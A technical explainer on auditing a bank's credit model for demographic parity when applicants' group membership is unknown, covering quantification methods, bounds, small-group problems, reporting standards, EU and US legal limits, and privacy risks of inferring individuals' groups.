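| Assumed false positive rate | Prevalence among approved | Gap |
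|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 18.2% | −0.244 |
| 0.175 | 14.3% | −0.296 |
| 0.200 | 10.0% | −0.357 |
| 0.225 | 5.3% | −0.432 |
| 0.250 | 0.0% | −0.526 |

Rates above 0.25 would imply a negative prevalence. As Edwards and colleagues advise, the analysis leaves out such impossible combinations.

A fuller analysis varies all four rates at once. If each true positive rate could be off by 0.10 and each false positive rate by 0.05, the gap could be anywhere from −0.60 to −0.06. These limits are a judgement, which the bank should justify, for instance by reporting how much the rates differed between surveys in earlier years. Including sampling error would extend the range past zero, since the gap's standard error was about 0.07.

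The bank can avoid choosing limits by working backwards from a conclusion. The gap is zero when group 1 is equally common in both strata, so the bank can ask which error rates would imply a prevalence of 40% among the approved. No false positive rate would imply this if the true positive rate is 0.7, but a true positive rate of 0.475 with a false positive rate of 0.10 would. Whether those rates are plausible depends on whom the model approves. In the earlier example where approved members of group 1 lived mostly among other groups, the classifier's true and false positive rates in that stratum were 0.40 and 0.10. With a plain count of 25%, those rates would put the prevalence at 50% and the gap at +0.10. If the bank thinks its survey could have missed such a pattern, it should not claim to know the direction of the gap.

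For PACC, the same formulas apply with the average probabilities for members and non-members in place of *t* and *f*. For EM, an auditor can shift the calibrated scores up or down and see how much the gap changes.

### When decisions and groups are in separate data sets

In the bank's audit, the survey links group membership to the audited model's decisions, because the bank can run the model on the respondents. An outside auditor often cannot do this, and may have one data set with decisions and neighbourhoods and another with groups and neighbourhoods, but no record that contains both a person's decision and group. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the gap is then generally unidentifiable, meaning that different gaps fit both data sets exactly, even with unlimited data.

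What the data do determine is a range. Take the people who share one proxy value, such as a neighbourhood. If there are *N* of them, of whom *A* were approved and *M* belong to group 1, then

max(0, *A* + *M* − *N*) ≤ approved members of group 1 ≤ min(*A*, *M*)

The upper limit holds because approved members cannot outnumber the approved people or the members. The lower limit is above zero when members outnumber rejected people, because some members must then have been approved. Adding up the limits over all proxy values gives the lowest and highest possible number of approved members, which determine the range of possible gaps.

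Suppose an auditor has only the label from the bank's attribute classifier as a proxy, and knows how many applicants with each label were approved. The auditor learns from a separate data set that 57.6% of people labelled as group 1 belong to it, as do 12.7% of people without that label.

| Label | People | Approved | Members of group 1 | Fewest approved members | Most approved members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
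| Group 1 | 3,400 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Group 0 | 6,600 | 3,000 | 840 | 0 | 840 |
| All | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 0 | 1,840 |

If the model approved no members, the group rates are 0% and 55.6%, and the gap is −0.556. If it approved 1,840, the rates are 65.7% and 30.0%, and the gap is +0.357. Every value in between is possible. The range includes both the true gap of −0.357 and the probabilistic count's estimate of −0.080. That estimate depends on the further assumption that decision and group are unrelated among people with the same label.

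To use the range, the auditor still has to assume that the 57.6% and 12.7% hold for the applicants as well as for the data set they came from. This assumption is true under covariate shift but generally not under label shift.

A proxy narrows the range if it predicts either the group or the decision well. Chen and colleagues' first lender decides by neighbourhood alone. It approved all 100 people in the high-income neighbourhood, 30 of them from group 1, so the lower and upper limits on the number of approved people from group 1 are both 30 there. It approved no one in the low-income neighbourhood, so both limits are 0 there, and the data determine the gap exactly. The data also determine the gap exactly when a bank uses all of its model's features as the proxy, provided it can estimate the group membership probabilities accurately.

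Kallus and colleagues applied their bounds to US mortgage data with self-reported race. They used county, income or both as proxies for race in 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide, and all included zero once sampling error was added. Sampling error added little to the width, almost all of which came from the weak proxies. When they applied the bounds to doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to make the ranges much narrower.

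Extra assumptions can also narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues assumed that people with the same decision and similar incomes have similar chances of belonging to a given racial group, but this narrowed the income-based mortgage range only slightly. Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single number, but the data cannot confirm them. Adjusted counts and EM produce a single number by assuming label shift within decisions and using a sample that records both group and decision.

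### What published totals can show

*Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) considers an auditor with no individual records. In one example, a health insurer publishes how many people in each US state it classifies as at risk of diabetes, and government agencies publish how many have the disease. The auditor knows each group's size, the share of its members with a positive outcome and the share with a positive prediction.

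Their method concerns equalised odds, not demographic parity. It measures unfairness as the fraction of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, and error as the fraction it classifies wrongly. Many combinations of the two can fit the published totals. The researchers call a weighted sum of the two the discrepancy, and the method finds its smallest possible value.

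Group totals can be enough to show that a lender violates equalised odds. Suppose a lender satisfies equalised odds, so that in both groups it approves the same share *T* of the people who would repay and the same share *F* of those who would default. The difference between the groups' approval rates then equals (*T* − *F*) times the difference between their repayment shares. Since *T* − *F* cannot exceed 1, approval rates of 14.3% and 50% require repayment shares at least 35.7 percentage points apart. If 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 would repay, the shares are only 20 points apart, so the lender violates equalised odds regardless of which people it approved.

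This method is hard to use in the bank's audit because it needs each group's approval rate as an input. The bank would have to estimate those rates first, and their errors would carry over into the bound. An auditor who already knows the rates can subtract one from the other to get the demographic parity gap, so the bounds are useful for checking whether a known gap is compatible with equalised odds. They work best with many groups, such as 50 states. With two groups, only two totals constrain the bounds, and Sabato and Yom-Tov find that they can be very loose.

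### Small groups

A rare group makes all of these problems worse. Write *u* and *v* for the group's prevalence among the approved and the rejected, *a* for the approval share and *g* for the group's share of all applicants. A small error in *u* changes the gap by the size of the error times

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*v*/*g*² + (1 − *v*)/(1 − *g*)²]

This multiplier is 1.5 for the bank's group 1, where *g* = 28%. It is 15 for the rare group considered at the start, which makes up 1% of the approved, 3% of the rejected and 2.2% of all applicants. The true gap for that rare group is −0.223.

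Suppose the bank's survey includes 400 people whom the model would approve, 4 of them from the rare group, and the classifier's error rates are still 0.7 and 0.2. The standard error of the prevalence among the approved is 4.2 percentage points, about the same as before, but the prevalence is now only 1%. After clipping at zero, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 9.2%. Even with the prevalence among the rejected fixed at its true value, the gap could be from −0.41 to +0.29. The standard error would still be 1.3 points with perfectly known error rates, so a larger survey would not be enough.

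Small violations of label shift also matter more. If the false positive rate among approved applicants is 0.21 instead of the assumed 0.20, the bank's estimate is roughly two points too high, the same error that hid this group's gap in the earlier example.

The bounds of Kallus and colleagues can become useless for such a group. If approved people and rejected people each outnumber the group's members at every proxy value, the model could have approved all of the members or none, so the bounds run from 0% to 100%.

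Combining attributes splits large groups into small ones. A bank that wants separate figures for women and men in group 1 must divide its 40 approved member respondents between them, and divide them again for each further attribute. The bank can merge small groups, but the merged rate can hide a low approval rate in one of them.

### What the audit should report

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine items for audit reports. The study used US census survey data to simulate audits that choose among five methods of training or adjusting a model, some of them designed to make it fairer. When some or all of the demographic labels were hidden from training, the recommended method differed from that of a fully labelled audit in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the fully labelled audit with a different random seed and a different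 selection of records changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. A reader who saw only the 37.3% would blame the missing labels for instability that the audit had even with all the labels.

The items are meant for audits that recommend a method, but most have a counterpart when a bank estimates a gap:

| Tomar's item | Counterpart in the bank's audit |
|---|---|
| Candidate methods | Every quantifier the bank tried, with its estimate |
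| Selection rule | How the bank chose one, preferably before seeing the gaps |
| Equivalent candidates | Methods that had to agree, such as EM and the adjusted count with a two-valued score |
| Variation between reruns | How much the gap moves with different random subsets in cross-validation |
| Available labels | Number of respondents in each combination of group and decision |
| Why labels are missing | Who did not answer the survey, and the likely reasons |
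| Gaps for combined attributes | Gaps by race and sex together, or a statement that the survey is too small |
| Worst-off group's result | Each group's approval rate beside the gap |
| Identity of the worst-off group | How often another group comes last across bootstrap samples |

A report should give approval rates alongside the gap, because a lender can close the gap by approving fewer people from the favoured group. Tomar found a similar pattern in one of the five methods, which adjusts decision thresholds to equalise the groups' error rates. It reduced the gap between groups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but cut accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off group.

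New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for employment decisions, already requires some of these items. Audits published under the law must compare groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, and must state how many people's categories are unknown. The city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Estimates for these small groups are the least reliable, but leaving them out could hide a large disparity.

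Tomar's simulations used everyone's true group to measure the results, so the standard has no item for the error in an estimated group rate. A bank without group records needs to add three things: a sampling interval that includes the survey's error; the condition the estimate depends on, with a sensitivity range for violations of it; and any denominators near zero or prevalences it had to clip.

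In the running example, the bank could report a gap of −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to −0.22, assuming the survey's error rates apply to its applicants. Alongside this estimate, it should report the range from −0.60 to −0.06 for moderate changes in those rates and note that sampling error would extend that range past zero. If the bank had no sample linking groups to decisions, it should report only the bounds, from −0.56 to +0.36. A range that includes zero means the audit could not tell which group the model approves more often, and the bank should not present it as evidence of parity.

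## Where the labelled sample comes from, and what the method reveals about individuals

An organisation can get the group labels for its auxiliary sample in several ways, and each misses different people. The adjusted count and EM can still work when response rates depend on group and decision, but generally not when they also depend on people's features.

### Sources of group labels

An organisation can include an optional question about the protected attribute on its application form or user profile. People answer before the model decides, so the decision cannot affect who responds, but their features can. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that some people withhold their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the opposite sex, because they fear discrimination. Response then depends on both group and field, so pooling the fields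 would break label shift within decisions. Auditing each field separately could restore it, if the sample is large enough. Response rates can also be low. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta.

The decision can affect who answers a later survey or interview, as in the earlier example where rejected members of group 1 answered less often. Applicants' features can also affect who answers, since younger applicants may ignore letters and people who have moved may never receive them. The bank could ask interviewers to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not reply. If the attribute classifier's error rates are similar for the people reached this way and for those who answered at once, the error rates estimated from the survey are more credible.

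Fabris and colleagues also cite proposals for people to disclose their group to a trusted third party, or to share it in encrypted form. Such schemes may persuade people who distrust the bank to respond, and whether someone responds would then depend less on their group and the bank's decision about them. But disclosure is voluntary, and people's willingness to do it may still vary with age or neighbourhood.

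When labelled data were gathered for another purpose, the people in them have usually been selected by their features. A bank that records the race of mortgage applicants could use their data to audit its credit card model, if it also has the card model's input features for them. Mortgage applicants are likely to have higher incomes than card applicants from the same group, so label shift within decisions is implausible. Covariate shift is more plausible if the bank records everything that distinguishes the two sets of applicants, and in that case the probabilistic count is the better choice.

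Measuring the gap directly on a borrowed sample can be badly misleading. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then measured its gap between the sexes on data from each of the other states. The gap was 0.01 in California, but the estimates from other states' data were off by about 0.13 on average.

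Experts can sometimes supply the missing labels for a random sample of the deployed population, which avoids non-response. However, their labels record how a person appears to someone else, which may differ from how that person identifies. The bank would then be estimating approval rates for different groups.

### When response depends on features

Suppose the bank surveys its 4,000 approved applicants. City residents answer a third as often as rural residents, and in both places members of group 1 answer half as often as everyone else. The attribute classifier detects group 1 more easily in cities, but it also produces more false positives there.

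| Approved applicants | Number | Response rate | Respondents | Respondents labelled group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, city | 200 | 5% | 10 | 9 |
| Group 1, countryside | 200 | 15% | 30 | 15 |
| Group 0, city | 1,800 | 10% | 180 | 54 |
| Group 0, countryside | 1,800 | 30% | 540 | 54 |

The survey gives a true positive rate of 24 ÷ 40, or 0.60, and a false positive rate of 108 ÷ 720, or 0.15. Among all approved applicants the rates are 0.70 and 0.20, because more of them live in cities. The plain count is again 25%, so the adjusted count is

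(0.25 − 0.15) ÷ (0.60 − 0.15) = 22.2%

The true prevalence is 10%, but the survey's prevalence is 40 ÷ 760, or 5.3%. With the correct figure of 40% for rejected applicants, the adjusted count would give a gap of −0.193 instead of −0.357.

The bank knows where everyone lives, so it can correct this by estimating prevalence separately for the city and the countryside. In the city, the plain count is 36% and the true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a prevalence of 10%. In the countryside, the plain count is 14% and the rates are 0.5 and 0.1, which also gives 10%. But the city's true positive rate now comes from only 10 people. Splitting the sample by every feature that might affect response would soon leave some cells empty, and the bank cannot split by a reason for not answering if it didn't record that reason.

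### What EU law allows

EU data protection law places special restrictions on data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and certain other characteristics. The AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it. The old exception covered only organisations that develop high-risk AI systems (providers). Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems (deployers), and providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that bought its credit-scoring model can therefore use the exception too.

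The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. According to the regulation's preamble, providers should be able to start looking for bias before those duties apply.

An organisation may use the exception only where strictly necessary, and it must meet several conditions:

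- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, applies safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
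- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

These conditions favour small samples. If 1,000 respondents are enough to measure the gap, a bank would struggle to show that it needs the race of all 10,000 applicants. The deletion rule prevents the bank from keeping one survey as a permanent benchmark, though error rates from an old survey may be wrong for new applicants anyway.

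The exception doesn't allow other parties to access the data, so it is a poor fit for a scheme that uses a trusted third party. Such a scheme would more naturally rest on people's explicit consent, which is a separate ground for processing under EU law. The bank's own predictions may also count as data revealing ethnic origin if it stores an applicant's probability of belonging to an ethnic group beside their name.

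The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that any extension stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity throughout. Article 4a permits, but does not require, bias detection by deployers and by providers of systems that are not high-risk.

### What US credit law allows

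Regulation B still forbids US creditors to ask about race in most non-mortgage lending, except for a self-test. This exception dates from the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003). The creditor must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is monitoring its own compliance, and that the law forbids discrimination based on their answer or on a refusal to answer. If it plans to record some information from surname or visual observation when applicants do not answer, it must also say so.

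Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test must be designed and used specifically to check a creditor's compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, and it must produce information that loan files and similar records do not contain. The official commentary gives surveying mortgage applicants as an example, so a survey of credit card applicants could qualify.

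Predicting race from names and addresses in existing loan files does not count as a self-test. The rule on requests for information restricts asking and does not mention prediction, so it does not appear to stop a bank from running an attribute classifier. But the results lack the legal privilege that protects a self-test from government agencies and applicants in cases under the Act. If an audit combines a survey with loan files, the privilege covers analysis of the survey's results, but not the loan files or information derived from them.

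To keep the privilege, the bank must take corrective action if the test shows that a violation is more likely than not. It may share the results with an independent auditor working for it, but it loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes any part of them, including the estimated gap.

The CFPB's 2026 rule took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). In the agency's view, unequal approval rates alone do not violate the Act, so a survey designed only to measure demographic parity arguably no longer checks compliance with it. If so, the bank would lose both the privilege and the permission to ask about race, because both depend on conducting a valid self-test. A survey designed to look for intentional discrimination, with the gap in approval rates as one piece of evidence, would be easier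 to defend. Checking compliance with a state law would not be enough, since the self-test rules exclude tests of compliance with other laws.

Courts may overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes one lawsuit that fair-housing groups and two companies filed in May 2026, before the October lawsuit mentioned earlier.

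Some lenders to small businesses will have another source of labels once they start collecting the data that Regulation B requires. That collection now has a single starting date of 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

### Good totals from poor individual predictions

Even where the law allows an attribute classifier, someone could use it to infer which applicants belong to group 1. Fabris and colleagues argue that quantification reduces this risk because a method can estimate a group's share accurately while predicting individuals' membership poorly, which they call decoupling.

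They tested it on the Adult data, again shifting the share of men in the auxiliary sample or in the deployed population. For each method, they compared the error in the estimated prevalence with two measures of individual prediction:

accuracy = correct labels ÷ all labels

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 is 1 when every label is right and 0 when the classifier finds no members of the group. The F1 scores for the plain count and PACC use the labels from the underlying logistic regression. The score for EM uses labels that mark a person as male when the updated probability is above 50%.

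PACC estimated prevalence much better than the plain count and about as well as EM. Its individual predictions were no better than the plain count's, because both methods use the same classifier, and under some shifts they were worse than random guessing. EM improved both the prevalence estimates and the individual predictions, but its individual predictions became unreliable under large shifts. When few men remained in a deployed stratum, EM labelled hardly anyone as male, so its F1 score was low even though its prevalence estimate was good.

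### What a low F1 score hides

The experiment shows that accurate totals don't require accurate labels. Its accuracy and F1 scores can't show that the methods reveal little about individuals, because both depend on the cutoff used to assign labels.

Of the bank's 4,000 approved applicants, 400 belong to group 1. The attribute classifier correctly labels 280 of them as group 1 and wrongly gives 720 other applicants the same label. EM assigns a 28% probability of belonging to group 1 to each of the 1,000 people with that label, and 4% to each of the other 3,000.

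| Method of labelling individuals | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier's labels | 79% | 0.40 |
| EM's updated probabilities, cutoff at 50% | 90% | 0 |

No one passes EM's cutoff, so its F1 score is the worst possible. But EM's probabilities are exactly right in this example, and people with the group 1 label are seven times as likely to belong to the group as everyone else. Anyone who wanted to target or avoid group 1 could use the list of 1,000, which contains 70% of the group's approved members.

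PACC and the adjusted count offer little more protection. Someone who has the classifier's labels, its error rates and the estimated prevalence needs only Bayes' rule to calculate an updated probability:

0.10 × 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 28%

This figure is the same as EM's. EM was designed to improve individual labels and updates them as part of its procedure, but any good prevalence estimate makes the same update possible. Decoupling therefore describes what happens when a misuser uses PACC's labels without updating them.

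### From estimating disparities to picking out people

Tools designed to measure groups have already been used to identify individuals. Researchers designed BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, to measure health care disparities across populations. Fabris and colleagues recount that others later used it to identify people who might be eligible for settlements over discriminatory auto lending. Errors have different consequences in this second use. If 100 people each have an 80% probability of being Black, 80 may be an excellent estimate of how many are Black. But sending payments to all 100 would include about 20 people who are not Black, while Black borrowers with less typical surnames and addresses could miss out.

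Fabris and colleagues also raise objections that greater accuracy would not resolve. An attribute classifier learns which traits go with which group, so it can encode stereotypes and misclassify people who do not fit them. A wrong prediction can misgender someone, and assigning someone a gender without asking them can cause harm even when the label is correct. Fabris and colleagues therefore prefer self-reported labels, but only the survey respondents report their own. The applicants whose group the bank infers have not agreed to this.

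Fixed categories can also hide people who do not fit any of them. In an audit with two groups, the prevalences must add up to 100%, so the method divides people who belong to neither group between the two, and the results don't show this. The bank can add categories to its survey, but a small category may have too few respondents for a usable estimate.

### Weaker classifiers and restricted access

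Using a weak classifier can limit misuse, and the adjusted count still corrects for its errors. If the true and false positive rates among approved applicants were 0.55 and 0.35 instead of 0.70 and 0.20, people labelled as group 1 would have a 15% chance of belonging to it instead of 28%, and everyone else would have a 7% chance instead of 4%.

The weaker classifier that provides this protection nearly triples the standard error of the prevalence estimate. Restoring the original precision would take about 15,000 approved respondents instead of 400, but the bank has approved only 4,000 people. Fabris and colleagues suggest that future methods could be trained to estimate prevalence well while keeping individual predictions deliberately poor, ideally with a precise privacy guarantee, which their experiment does not provide.

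Restricting access to individual predictions does not make the estimates less precise, because the adjusted count needs only the number of applicants with each predicted label in each decision stratum, and EM needs only the number with each score. A closed system could calculate these totals, delete the individual scores and release only the totals. The bank would still have to control access to the classifier, because anyone with a copy could run it on a customer's record.

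Totals can also leak information. If an analyst requests the plain count for all 4,000 approved applicants and then for the same group minus one person, the difference reveals that person's label. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both groups are large. The system could refuse overlapping requests or add random noise to its answers.

### Audits that add noise

P2NIA, the design that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose, adds noise in a controlled way. It is for an outside auditor and a company that already holds group labels:

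1. The auditor tells the company which protected group to examine and how many records to provide.
2. The company runs its model on its own data.
3. It either randomises the records or generates synthetic ones with similar statistics.
4. The auditor receives these records and calculates the gap from them.

The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what the auditor sees. Adding one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, so a smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger protection.

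One method in P2NIA is randomised response. For an attribute with *k* possible values, it keeps the true value with probability

*e*^ε ÷ (*e*^ε + *k* − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. With two groups and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, it keeps 75% of the labels and flips 25%. If 40% of people belong to group 1, then 45% will have that label after randomisation, and the auditor can recover the true share:

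(0.45 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.40

This is the adjusted count with randomisation in place of the attribute classifier. Here the auditor knows the error rates exactly because the company chose them.

A bank without group records cannot apply P2NIA directly to its applicants, but it could use randomised response in its survey. Respondents would randomise their own answers, so the bank would never learn anyone's group for certain. It would have to correct for the randomisation when measuring the attribute classifier's error rates. With 500 respondents and a true share of 40%, the noise would also double the standard error of the estimated share from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

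The value of ε determines how much protection people get. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give typical values from 0.01 to ln 3, but note that values used in practice reach 10 and that Apple reports using 4 or 8. With two groups and ε = 4, randomised response would hide very little, because it would leave 98% of the labels unchanged.

Even a small ε protects only the people whose records enter the calculation. A classifier trained on noisy survey answers can still learn that certain postcodes and occupations are common in group 1, and use this to predict the group of applicants who never answered the survey.
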